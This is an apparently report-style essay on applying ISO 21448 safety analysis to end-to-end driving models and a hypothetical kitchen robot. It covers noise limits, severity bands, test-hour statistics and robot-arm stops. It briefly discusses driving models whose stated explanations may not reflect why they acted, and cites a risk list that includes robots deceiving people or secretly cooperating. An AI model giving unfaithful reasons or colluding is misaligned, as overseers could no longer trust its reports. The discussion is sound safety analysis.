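An engineer cannot apply SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians to a model with no separate detector. If the car drives toward a pedestrian, its path does not show whether the network failed to detect the person or detected the person and planned badly.

One response is to define triggering conditions by their results. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts a simulated scenario as a triggering condition if the system violates a safety constraint at any point during the run. This definition works for any driving system, regardless of its internal design, but it does not identify the weakness that caused the violation. If the car takes an unsafe path near a flatbed trailer, an engineer cannot tell whether the trailer, the light or the shape of the road was responsible.

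Engineers can narrow down the cause by changing one feature of the input at a time and comparing the resulting paths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did this in *When and How Severely* with Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model from Nvidia, where both work. The model uses several camera views and the car's recent motion to plan 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds. It also writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

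They altered each of 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways, producing 15,968 altered clips. Two versions were darker or brighter than the original, and two had simulated fog. The other four had random noise with a standard deviation σ of 10, 30, 50 or 70, added to pixel values that usually run from 0 to 255. A σ of 10 resembles ordinary sensor noise, and 70 represents the noise from a camera in very low light.

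The main measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions $\hat{p}_t$ and the positions $p_t$ that the recorded car actually reached:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{t=1}^{64} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert.$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is 2.00 meters on clean images, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj reported in *Lost in Fog* (2026), their earlier paper on the same data. Driving straight ahead at constant speed would give an ADE of 6.32 meters. They treat a noise level as acceptable if the ADE stays less than 15% above its value on clean images.

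### Why one noise limit is misleading

For all clips together, the highest acceptable noise level is 50. The results differ by type of maneuver:

| Maneuver | Clips | ADE on clean images | 15% allowance | Highest acceptable σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 1.31 m | 0.20 m | 50 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 0.26 m | 50 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 0.23 m | 70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 0.47 m | 70 |
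| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 0.32 m | 70 |
| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 0.37 m | 70 |

Four of the six maneuvers stay within the allowance at a σ of 70, the highest level tested, so their real limits may be higher. The overall limit is lower because it comes from an average that includes the more sensitive maneuvers, and vehicle following has the most clips. At a σ of 70, the average for clips with a classified maneuver was 2.214 meters, 5 millimeters over the permitted 2.209. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that a company applying the overall limit everywhere would restrict the car at intersections for no benefit. The overall limit can also be too loose. When the car edged right around an obstacle, the model stayed within the allowance only up to a σ of 30, though this result comes from seven clips, too few to rely on.

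The need for precision appears to matter more than the complexity of the scene. Traffic lights and crossing cars stand out even in a noisy image, but following a vehicle requires continuously estimating its distance.

The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly drew new random samples from their clips. The limit for passing stayed at 70 in 87% of the samples, but the limit for stop signals stayed the same in only 56% and the limit for intersections in 58%. The limit for right turns stayed the same in 97.5%, but there were only 40 right turns, and their error fell as noise increased, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute to the small sample.

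The percentage rule also allows more added error for maneuvers that the model performs less accurately on clean images. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj list stop signals among the most vulnerable scenarios, with up to 0.36 meters of added error. That is just within the 0.37 meters allowed for stop signals but would far exceed the 0.20 meters allowed for lane keeping. The high noise limit for stop signals therefore does not mean that noise affects them less.

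### Six bands of severity

A limit on average error does not show how bad the worst cases are, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared the path planned from each altered clip with the path planned from the clean one. They focused on the 5,443 pairs, about a third of the total, in which the model's explanation changed. They modeled the deviations between the paths in these pairs as a mixture of bell curves. Six curves fitted best, and they treat these as bands of severity. The two lowest bands contain about two-thirds of the cases, and the two highest about 5%.

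The average deviation ranges from 5.3 meters in the lowest band to 124.2 meters in the highest, but these figures combine the displacement at all 64 points. On the usual reading of the formula, if every point shifts equally, the combined figure is eight times the shift at each point. The lowest band would then correspond to a shift of about 0.7 meters and the highest to about 16 meters. A deviation of more than 5 meters could likewise be a shift of just over 0.6 meters, much less than the width of one lane, although *Lost in Fog* describes it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed.

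The bands distinguish maneuvers that have the same noise limit. Passing and stop signals both have a limit of σ = 70, but when the explanation changes, 11.8% of stop-signal cases fall in the two highest bands, compared with 3.3% of passing cases and 2.9% of lane-keeping cases. A model that goes when it should stop produces a completely different path, while drifting in its lane changes the path only slightly.

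Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose that the ODD specify, for each maneuver, a maximum noise level and a maximum share of severe deviations. To apply these limits on the road, a car would have to measure its camera noise and determine which maneuver it was about to perform. An end-to-end model might have to identify the maneuver from the same noisy images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also do not say what share of severe deviations is acceptable, so a developer still has to choose the acceptance criterion that ISO 21448 requires.

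The six bands may or may not be distinct kinds of failure, because a mixture of bell curves can need several components to fit a single smooth but lopsided distribution. Priyadershi and Frtunikj present the bands as a summary of this dataset, not as a description of how the model makes decisions.

### What trajectory error leaves out

The study has no data on collisions, near misses or broken traffic rules. A path can differ from the recorded one and be just as safe, for instance if the model brakes earlier in fog. A half-meter error may not matter on an empty road but could cause a crash when the car passes a cyclist. ADE does not distinguish safe deviations from dangerous ones because it measures distance from the recorded path, not from other road users.

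The test was also "open-loop", meaning that the model's plan did not affect which images it received next. On the road, a car that drifts left sees the road from a new position, and it may correct the mistake or make it worse. To measure collisions, engineers would need a closed-loop test, in which a simulator moves the car according to each plan and generates the next images. The model could not have driven a car in real time on the study's hardware, because each plan covered 6.4 seconds but took 8 to 15 seconds to compute.

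The study shows that noise, a triggering condition in ISO's causal chain, changes the vehicle's planned behavior, but it does not show how often the change is hazardous or leads to harm. Engineers could still use the results to decide where to concentrate closed-loop tests, for example on stop signals seen through a noisy camera.

### Can the model's explanation count as evidence?

Alpamayo R1's explanations might replace some of the information that engineers lose without a detector. If the model writes that it is slowing for a vehicle ahead, it appears to have detected that vehicle. In one case from *Lost in Fog*, the model's explanation for a clean image was that the car should keep its distance from the vehicle in front. With heavy noise, the model wrote that nothing needed attention and left out the braking the situation required.

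Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that this pattern was common. When a perturbation changed the explanation, the path deviated by an average of 21.8 meters on their combined measure, compared with 4.1 meters when the wording stayed the same. When they tested a changed explanation as an alarm for large deviations, it caught 79% of them under mild noise and gave a false alarm in 4% of the other cases. In darkened images, 39% of the explanations changed although the average error rose by only 5 centimeters, so a change in wording might reveal a problem before the average error does.

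The model's planning error was also about 12% lower when it wrote explanations than when the engineers cut off its text after a single token (a word or part of one). This suggests that the text contributes to the plan, although the cutoff also reduced how much computation the model did before choosing its path.

But the alarm is less reliable when it is most needed. Under the heaviest noise, it caught only 63% of large deviations and gave false alarms in 27% of the other cases. Across all eight perturbations, the explanation stayed word for word the same in about a third of the large deviations. The model's statements that the lane ahead was clear also sounded equally confident whether the image was clean or corrupted. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests how corrupted images affect both the accuracy of a successor, Alpamayo 1.5, and how well that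 model's confidence matches its accuracy.

The alarm also requires a clean copy of each image for comparison, which a car in fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but they have not tested this. Even at a 4% false alarm rate, a car that ran one check for every 6.4-second plan would get about 23 false alarms an hour, far too many for each one to trigger a stop.

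Whether the explanation changed is more informative than what it says. In the later study, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the path deviated no more when the explanation was completely rewritten than when it was moderately edited. In 71% of the changed explanations, the stated action stayed in the same category. An investigator who read only the new explanation would often not learn that the path had changed substantially.

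All these results are correlations. Noise could disrupt the text and the path separately, without the text influencing the driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that an explanation that matches the action may still be unfaithful, because the match does not establish that the stated reasons produced the action. For example, a model could stop at a red light because the car ahead stopped, but cite the light as its reason, and the explanation would look correct until the car ahead ran a red light.

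Engineers can test for this with interventions, and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes two. In one, the experimenters alter the model's reasoning and measure whether its planned path changes. In the other, they edit the image to remove the object the model cited, then check how the reasoning and path respond. If the model cites a pedestrian as its reason for braking but plans the same path after the pedestrian is removed, its explanation is poor evidence of why it braked.

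An explanation can therefore help engineers find cases to investigate, and a change in it may be a useful warning signal alongside others. A safety case that relied on the explanation to show what the car had detected would first need intervention tests of this kind, run in the same poor conditions the car will drive in.

### A safety case for SimLingo

SimLingo, another VLA driving system, accepts instructions in ordinary language, which creates a hazard that SMIRK does not have. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops reusable argument templates for this problem and applies them to SimLingo.

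Yu and colleagues' top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. They restrict this claim to the CARLA driving simulator, where the car's sensor is a camera and other road users behave randomly. They then divide it into claims about what the system can do, such as interpret the camera images, reject dangerous instructions and accept safe ones. They divide the claims about instructions further by driving situation, using a list of nine that includes intersections, overtaking and reversing.

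To identify dangerous instructions, they considered what could go wrong in each situation and rated the severity, likelihood and controllability of the result. They also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. Without these, a car could satisfy the safety case by refusing everything. Refusing can also be dangerous, for example if a passenger asks the car to pull over because someone is choking.

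The weakest part of the method is the evidence. Its last step is to search the system's documentation for material that supports each of the most detailed claims. SMIRK has a 7% limit for missed pedestrians, but Yu and colleagues set no similar limit on how often SimLingo can wrongly accept dangerous instructions. They plan to extend the templates to ambiguous or malicious instructions, inconsistent perception and the handling of uncertainty.

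Perception is the most serious of these gaps because the danger of an instruction depends on the scene. If the model does not detect the person behind the car, it has no basis for rejecting the instruction to reverse. The safety case has separate claims for interpreting images and rejecting instructions, but one mistake by the network could make both fail. In the Cruise car, a single perception error similarly affected both the driving and the fallback.

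### What the AI standards add

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to the AI parts of a car. It covers the full life of a learned component, from deriving its safety requirements and analyzing its training data to retraining and reapproving it after release. It also models how errors specific to AI arise and provides guidance on building the safety argument.

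The standard's treatment of data is especially relevant to VLA models because the demonstrations they learn from largely replace a written specification. If the training clips contain few stop signals in poor light, reviewers could find this gap in the dataset before anyone tests the car.

However, ISO states that the document cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. The document leaves hazard analysis to existing standards and does not detail particular methods, such as the deep neural networks that every VLA model uses. A developer who follows it would still have to justify a number like the 15% allowance. The document is a provisional specification, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

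ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers all industries. It sorts AI technologies into classes by how well existing safety standards apply to them, and separately by how the system uses them. Existing standards are enough for the simplest class. The obstacles it lists to testing AI include the lack of a specification written in advance and the difficulty of separating one behavior from the rest. Both apply to Alpamayo R1. For example, retraining it to handle stop signals better could change how it follows other cars.

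TR 5469 informs developers but does not set requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would set them, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

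One of the measures in TR 5469 is a supervisor that keeps an AI system's behavior within safe limits. In a car, it could block any path planned by the VLA model that comes too close to a pedestrian. This requires locating the pedestrian, so the car would again need a separate detector, and engineers could again set a limit on how often the detector may miss someone.

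## A kitchen robot analyzed by the method of ISO 21448

A supervisor that keeps a car away from pedestrians works from a short list of things the car must not hit. There is no such list for a kitchen, where a frying pan is harmless when cold and dangerous when hot but looks the same either way. An engineer can still apply the steps of ISO 21448 to a household robot and see which of them work in a kitchen.

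This example uses a hypothetical robot with a wheeled base, one arm with a two-finger gripper, a camera on its head and another on its wrist. A VLA model controls the robot, and the user tells it to clear the table after dinner.

### What the robot should do, and what could go wrong

The process starts with the intended function. Suppose the developer specifies that the robot removes dishes, food and trash from a table and takes each item to its usual place. It carries up to 2 kg, moves no faster than a slow walk, and works in lit kitchens where adults and children may be present.

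This leaves far more undefined than the highway chauffeur's specification, which required it to stay between two lines. The word "clear" does not specify whether a vase of flowers should stay or a newspaper is trash. Most of these answers come only from the model's training demonstrations.

The developer then goes through what the robot can do (grasp, carry, put down, drive, ask the user) and considers when each action, or its absence, would be dangerous. The hazards include these:

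- The robot hits or pinches a person.
- The robot drops or breaks something that can cut or burn.
- The robot puts an object where it becomes dangerous, such as a plastic bowl on a hot stove.
- The robot stops partway through the task and leaves an unstable stack of plates.

The first hazard resembles a car crash, because the injury happens at once. In the third, the injury may come an hour later, when the robot is in another room. Sinha and colleagues describe such delays as typical of hazards that depend on what objects are and how people use them. A delay gives people more time to correct the mistake, but they may not know about it, so the developer cannot count on them to do so.

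### From trigger to harm

Two of the many possible chains of causes show the difference between a gap in the specification and a limit of performance.

| | Hot pan | Hidden glass |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional insufficiency** | Specification: nobody stated that a pan may be hot, or where a hot pan should go | Performance: the model misses clear glass against a bright reflection |
| **Triggering condition** | A pan that left the stove two minutes ago | Low sun shining on a glossy table |
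| **Hazardous behavior** | The robot puts the pan on a low shelf | The robot reaches for a plate and knocks the glass to the floor |
| **Dangerous situation** | A small child is in the kitchen | Someone walks in barefoot |
| **Harm** | A burned hand | A cut foot |

Nothing malfunctions while the robot moves the pan. The gripper tolerates the heat, the shelf has space, and the table ends up empty. The robot would pass a test that checks only whether the table is empty. The camera cannot measure heat, which contributes to the problem, but a robot with the same camera could follow a rule to treat every pan as hot.

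Such a rule can create a new hazard. If the robot returns every pan to the stove, it may put a pan containing oil on a burner that is still turned on. The developer therefore has to repeat the analysis after adding the rule, as with the torque limit on the highway chauffeur.

The hidden glass is different because the developer knows that tables have glasses on them and has specified that the robot must not knock them over. This case would be a silent failure as the literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term, because the robot keeps running and acts with apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world. The review's formal definition also covers an action that the system approves without sufficient evidence, even if nothing goes wrong. An arm that happens to miss the unseen glass by a centimeter would count. Near misses are more common than broken glasses,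 so recording them would give engineers more data.

To reduce this risk, the robot could look at the table from a second angle with its wrist camera before reaching. It could also move slowly enough that a light touch does not tip a glass. Or the developer could exclude direct sunlight from the operational design domain (ODD), provided the robot can detect it.

### How often models fail when the scene changes

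In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) generated 18,604 simulated tabletop scenes to test seven VLA models on four tasks, such as putting one object on another. The models did poorly even under standard conditions. In the easiest task, picking up an object, they succeeded in about 13% of scenes on average, and the best model succeeded in 34%.

The experimenters then took the 1,434 cases in which a model had succeeded and repeated each one under altered conditions. When they made the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, the models still succeeded in 61% of these cases. When they turned the camera by up to 5 degrees and moved it by up to 5 cm, the models succeeded in 34%. A knock against a cupboard could shift a household robot's camera by that much. Some of the failures may not have been caused by the changes, since a model whose output varies between runs could also fail on an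 identical repeat.

The models also had trouble with unfamiliar objects. Their average success rate at picking things up fell from 12.8% to 3.3% with 56 objects that were absent from the training data. Clutter caused mistakes too. In one scene with three drink cans, a model told to pick up the Pepsi took the 7 Up. In a kitchen, the same kind of mistake could put the wrong bottle in a child's lunch bag.

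The models in that study date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones are much better at standard tasks. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 40 simulated tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a coffee pot on it. It applied 22 kinds of disturbance one at a time, each at three strengths, and compared every disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same task from the same starting state. In 93,800 runs, the models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them.

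The next table gives the share of its undisturbed success that a model kept under some of the most damaging disturbances.

| Disturbance | Average of seven models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% of the image hidden | 33% | 23% and 44% |
| Errors in the gripper's reported position | 39% | 29% and 51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% and 69% |
| Actions delayed by a few steps | 48% | 42% and 59% |
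| Distracting clauses added to the instruction | 49% | 0.4% and 72% |

The worst disturbance, hiding part of the image, is also the closest to the glare in the kitchen example, although a patch hides everything behind it and glare may hide only the glass. The ranges for motion blur and distracting clauses are wide, so a developer cannot rely on the average and has to test its own model.

Both experiments measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether anyone would have been hurt. A robot that fails to pick up a plate may do no damage, and one that puts a hot pan on a low shelf may count as successful. The results also come from simulation. Chen and colleagues' models coped best with extra objects on the table, keeping 78% of their success on average under that disturbance. In the real-robot trials of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), however,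 extra objects reduced success more than any other factor, and lighting reduced it least. The models and setups differed, but a developer should not assume that the worst disturbance in a simulator will be the worst in a kitchen.

### Why the unknown hazardous area keeps growing

Sample kitchen scenarios fit the standard's four areas. An outside observer has to supply the examples in the lower row because the developer has not thought of them.

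| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a dry plate in even light | Area 2: a clear glass in low sun |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a birthday card that the robot moves to a drawer | Area 3: heart tablets that the robot moves to the same drawer, within a child's reach |

The hot pan was in Area 3 until someone thought of it, and it is now in Area 2.

A car maker decides what its highway system does, so what varies is mainly the road, weather and traffic. But the user of a kitchen robot can add a function with one sentence. If the robot accepts 100 instructions, encounters 300 kinds of object and works in 1,000 homes, there are 30 million possible combinations. One more instruction adds 300,000 combinations, one more kind of object adds 100,000, and one more home adds 30,000.

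Most of these are harmless, but if one in 10,000 is hazardous, each new instruction adds about 30 hazardous scenarios that nobody has examined. Some objects are also dangerous together, such as bleach and ammonia. Three hundred kinds of object form 44,850 pairs, and one more kind adds 300 pairs. Area 3 therefore grows unless the developer finds and fixes hazards faster than users introduce them.

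These counts exaggerate the problem in one respect, because many combinations are similar. A robot that can handle 100 kinds of mug will probably manage the next one, and one rule about hot cookware covers every pan in every home. How much this similarity helps depends on how well the model generalizes to new objects. The steep drop that Wang and colleagues measured is a reason for caution, although they tested older models.

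*ARGOS* (2026) describes a method that automatically generates hazardous scenarios for home robots by combining features of the situation, and derives safety requirements from them. It runs during development and can cover only the instructions and objects that someone supplies.

Another approach is to analyze each instruction when the user gives it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes SafeGate, a system in which a large language model examines the task, the surroundings and the user before the robot moves. It checks each for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, 12 checks in all. For tasks that pass, SafeGate also produces "safety contracts", conditions that software monitors while the robot works.

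SafeGate also records what it could not determine. It might list the pan's temperature as unknown, and the robot could then ask the user. This could close many gaps in a specification without anyone having to foresee them. It would help less with the hidden glass, because a language model cannot reason about an object missing from its description of the scene.

### The operational design domain of a robot that takes any instruction

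A car can compare its position with a map of the roads where it may drive, but a map of a home shows a robot only a small part of what matters for its safety. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by Chinese research groups, a label like "indoor operation" is too broad. It recommends that developers specify the robot's configuration, tools, loads, object types, workspace and permitted kinds of contact, as well as how close people may be and who supervises.

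For the kitchen robot, such an ODD might allow tableware and packaged food up to 2 kg, on a table without direct sunlight, with no child within 1.5 meters. It might exclude anything that has been on the stove in the past half hour. The robot would need a measurement or a record to check each condition, including a person detector, a light sensor and some way to track which objects had been on the stove. It would also have to recognize objects to enforce the limit on their types, and if its network misses a glass, the robot cannot detect that the glass is outside its ODD.

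The instruction is also part of the ODD, but it does not determine the rest of the domain. "Clear the table" may be a permitted task, yet the table may hold medicine, a burning candle or a sleeping cat. The robot may discover this only after it has started the task and is holding a plate.

The survey therefore proposes that software outside the model check permission continuously instead of only at startup. The software would allow, restrict or refuse each task, or refer it to a person. For example, the robot might slow down when someone comes near, or require approval before it uses a knife. This adapts the ODD to open instructions fairly well, but a family that gets frequent refusals may look for ways around them.

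### How many hours per task

A large company could afford to run a test fleet of 1,000 robots for 8 hours a day until they had logged 3 million hours, which would take 375 days. If no dangerous event occurred in that time, the test would be enough to show a rate below one per million hours.

That result, however, is an average over everything the robots did. If they divide their time equally among 500 tasks, each task gets 6,000 hours, and the same rule gives

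$$\lambda_{\text{task}} < \frac{3}{6{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000} \text{ per hour}.$$

The bound for each task is 500 times weaker than the bound for the fleet. If robots in 10,000 homes each spend 15 minutes a day clearing the table, they accumulate 912,500 hours of this task a year, so the test would not rule out about 450 dangerous events annually from clearing tables alone. The risk may sound acceptable for a single home, where 2,000 hours of this task take about 22 years.

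To establish a bound of one event per million hours for each of the 500 tasks, the fleet would need 1.5 billion hours, which would take more than 500 years to accumulate. Rare tasks are even harder to cover. A task that takes up one hour in 10,000 gets only 300 hours out of 3 million, which gives a bound of one event per 100 hours.

There is also a problem with making 500 claims at once. If every task really had one dangerous event per 2,000 hours, each would still have a 5% chance of a clean record, so about 25 tasks would pass by luck. A standard correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 500 tasks. The bound for each one then becomes

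$$\lambda_{\text{task}} < \frac{\ln(500/0.05)}{6{,}000} \approx \frac{9.2}{6{,}000},$$

or about one event per 650 hours.

Clearing a table and loading a dishwasher both involve grasping plates, but a developer can combine their test hours only if grasping is equally safe in both tasks. If the 500 tasks consisted of 20 basic skills used equally, combining hours by skill would give each skill 150,000 hours, enough to show a rate below one event per 50,000 hours. In a VLA model, however, the instruction affects the motion, so a skill may be safer in one task than in another. In two of the models Chen and colleagues tested, adding one distracting clause reduced success almost to zero, although the original instruction was still there. The danger from the hot pan also doesn't come from a failure of grasping, since the robot grasps the pan perfectly.

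The fleet's records also need to include delayed harm. A log that ends when the table is empty will not record a child touching the pan ten minutes later.

### Does the evidence survive a model update?

The 375-day test assumes that the model stays the same. Google DeepMind presented a new version of its whole-body robot model after about four months in 2026. In 120 days, the test fleet would log 960,000 hours, or 1,920 per task, which bounds the rate for each task at about one event per 640 hours. If the count restarts with a new version every four months, the developer can never show a lower rate.

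In a system with separate modules, most of the evidence about the object detector still applies after the planner is replaced. Retraining a VLA model can change all of its behavior at once, and it may introduce new dangers even if average performance improves. Chen and colleagues' results for two unrelated models illustrate this. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of undisturbed runs and CogACT in 94%, but under disturbances AVA-VLA's success rate fell to 50% and CogACT's to 58%. A developer choosing between them by the standard test would pick the one that performs worse in a difficult kitchen.

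*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that developers analyze the impact of every change that could affect safety. A minor change might need only targeted tests, while a change to the robot's core behavior may require a new evaluation of the whole system. It is difficult to tell which kind of change a retrained network is.

The developer could compromise by giving old hours partial credit. If each hour with the old model counted as a tenth of an hour, 3 million old hours would count as 300,000 and support a bound of one event per 100,000 hours. But the developer would have to justify the factor of a tenth, and a safety regression in a single task could make even that factor too high.

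Some of the work can be reused after a model update. Hot pans and low sun remain triggering conditions whichever model is running, so the hazard analysis, list of triggers and test scenes still apply. The developer can run the old and new models on identical scenes and examine every case where the new one does worse. Evidence about a separate device, such as one that limits the arm's force, also remains valid as long as the device and the assumptions about it do not change.

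### Extend the car standard, or start from a wider idea of safety?

In the white paper from the 2026 SAE World Congress, Li and colleagues favor extending established safety practice. They argue that hazard analysis, traceable requirements and layered safeguards still apply to learned systems, but must now account for training data and for performance that drifts over time. They list ISO 21448 and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, as useful foundations and expect both to need further development. They accept that nobody can list every scenario, and they recommend combining simulation, field data, monitoring and clear operating limits.

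The kitchen example gives this position some support, because the standard's terms distinguish the hot pan from the hidden glass in a way that leads to different remedies. However, the white paper summarizes a panel discussion and does not work through a particular robot, so it does not test whether the full process would be manageable.

Sinha and colleagues call for a wider notion of safety that developers build in from the collection of training data onward. They note that engineers traditionally define physical safety as avoiding a set of unsafe states, such as positions in which the arm touches a person, which lets them use mathematical methods that provide strong assurances. To handle the pan the same way, engineers would need a description of the world that included where the pan had been and who might touch it. Sinha and colleagues consider such a description extremely difficult to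 create.

Sinha and colleagues' list of risks also goes beyond ISO 21448. It includes deliberate misuse and cyberattacks, which the standard leaves out, and rude gestures, which an analysis limited to injuries would miss. It also includes robots that deceive people or secretly cooperate with each other. These additions matter for a robot in a family home, but they do not replace the standard's procedure. Sinha and colleagues offer a classification and a research agenda, but a developer would still need an acceptance criterion to decide whether to release a robot.

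The Chinese survey treats self-driving cars as a reference for robots but not a template. It proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0, where no claim has adequate support, to T5, where the developer can keep a claim justified as models and conditions change. Each rating applies to one version of a robot, with specified tasks, surroundings and supervision. The rating covers capability, safety, technical safeguards, evidence and management during use, and the weakest of these five areas limits it. A robot that clears tables well could therefore stay at a low level if nobody had studied the danger of it handling hot pans.

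The scheme would discourage companies from presenting a high success rate as proof of safety. But it leaves the numerical thresholds to future standards for each field, so two evaluators who accept different rates of injury could give the same kitchen robot different levels.

Or, who founded and runs the company STATE16, proposes that an independent layer check each action just before the robot moves. The layer would allow the action only if the information about the world is reliable, the action is physically feasible, and it follows the rules of the task and place. It would also keep a record for investigators. The layer could prevent the accident with the glass if it detected that glare had made the image unreliable. If it also classified the image as reliable, it would allow the same mistake.

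These positions are partly compatible, since a developer could use the causal chain from ISO 21448, assign a trust level and check each action. They differ most on whether a developer can set adequate limits before selling the robot. Li and colleagues advise companies to define these limits early. Sinha and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the common-sense rules a general-purpose robot must follow.

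### Certifying only a few tasks

A developer could reply that a robot does not have to be certified for every task at once. If the test fleet spent its 3 million hours on ten tasks instead of 500, each task would get 300,000 hours, enough to show a rate below one dangerous event per 100,000 hours. The developer could add tasks as evidence accumulated. Li and colleagues likewise expect progress first in focused uses with clear limits, and note that conventional automation is sometimes the better choice.

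Even a short list of tasks requires a capable model. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, trained for simulated household tasks, on 16 such tasks. Only four met the paper's requirement of at least 12 successes in 20 undisturbed attempts. Newer models may do better, but even that 60% success rate would be far too low for an unattended robot.

Separate software must enforce the restriction by deciding which requests to accept, because the same network can attempt many tasks outside the list. A user could describe an uncertified task in words used for certified tasks, for example by telling the robot to clear the table and put everything on the stove. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to certain highways, but the car did not enforce this. A similar warning in a robot's manual would probably be no more effective.

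Even if the robot may only clear tables, it can still encounter the pan, the tablets and the glass in the sun. The bound of one event per 100,000 hours would be meaningful only if the test tables resembled those in customers' homes. The approach is therefore most convincing where someone controls what the robot encounters. A warehouse operator can restrict a robot to boxes from a known inventory and keep visitors out of its aisle. In a home, the family would have to remember to remove the hot pan before asking the robot to clear the table, and the robot would still have to detect the pan if they forgot.

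## Where a robot arm should stop: choosing and triggering its fallback

A robot arm can usually stop within a fraction of a second and, unlike a car, does not need to reach a road shoulder first. But stopping the arm does not stop everything the task has started. Water keeps running out of a tilted kettle, a flame keeps heating a pan, and a locked gripper keeps pressing on a trapped hand. A fallback for an arm therefore has to specify what should trigger it and where the arm and the object should end up.

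### How industrial robots stop

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 its installation in a workplace. The 2025 revision spells out functional safety requirements that the older text left implicit and includes rules for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, came out later that year (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The ISO revision also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" (Wiley Industry News, 2025), which shifts attention from the arm to the whole task, because even a gentle arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

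An electrical standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop.

| Stop category | How the robot stops | Power afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts power at once and the brakes stop the joints | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control, then the controller cuts power | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm under control | On |

A category 0 stop works even if the electronics that drive the motors have failed, because it does not depend on them. However, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path, according to the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a robot arm maker. Frequent category 0 stops also wear out the brakes.

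In a category 1 stop, Universal Robots' arms stay on the programmed path. But the German accident insurers' association, DGUV, says in a guide based on the previous edition of ISO 10218 that the drive electronics used to slow the arm are not normally built to the standard required for safety functions. If these electronics fail just as the stop begins, the arm could coast or even speed up, so a separate timer has to cut the power after a set time.

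A category 2 stop leaves the motors on, so the arm can hold its position and resume quickly. For safety, a monitor has to check that the arm stays still.

A protective stop is the robot's automatic response to a safety device, for example when someone opens a gate or reaches through a light curtain. It can use category 0 or 1, or category 2 with that monitor. An emergency stop usually begins when a person presses a red button. Releasing the button must not restart the robot; restarting requires a separate start command. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a manual for ABB's robots, warns that the emergency stop only supplements other safeguards.

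These stops work well in a factory, where engineers know the task in advance and can keep people behind a fence. Even there, some hazards remain after the arm stops moving. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists limbs trapped between a robot and other equipment, parts released by a failing gripper, and hydraulic arms that drop when they lose pressure.

### When freezing is the wrong response

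Suppose the kitchen robot from the earlier example is making tea. It is pouring hot water at 25 ml per second into a cup with room for another 50 ml when something triggers a stop. If the arm freezes, the cup overflows two seconds later, and the water keeps flowing until its level in the kettle falls below the spout. This happens with all three stop categories, because each one stops the kettle at the angle it had reached.

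A robot holding a pan of oil over a flame has more time, but the oil keeps heating up and may catch fire. If the gripper has pinned someone's hand against the table, locked brakes can keep up the pressure, and the person may not be strong enough to push the arm away.

In each case the arm would meet only half of SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition, because it would have stopped but the situation would not be stable. A stopped car is usually stable too, since a parked car with its brakes on does not become more dangerous by itself, although traffic may make its position dangerous.

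Letting go is no better as a general rule. Opening the gripper may free a trapped hand, but it would also drop the kettle.

### An approved exit for each phase

Factories face a similar problem when a supervisor or control system cancels a robot's permission to continue in the middle of an action. In *Physical AI Safety*, published in the trade magazine Automation World in November, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposes that companies define approved exit states for this situation. He starts from the premise that physical actions are not "atomic", meaning that a robot cannot stop partway through and leave things as if the action had never begun.

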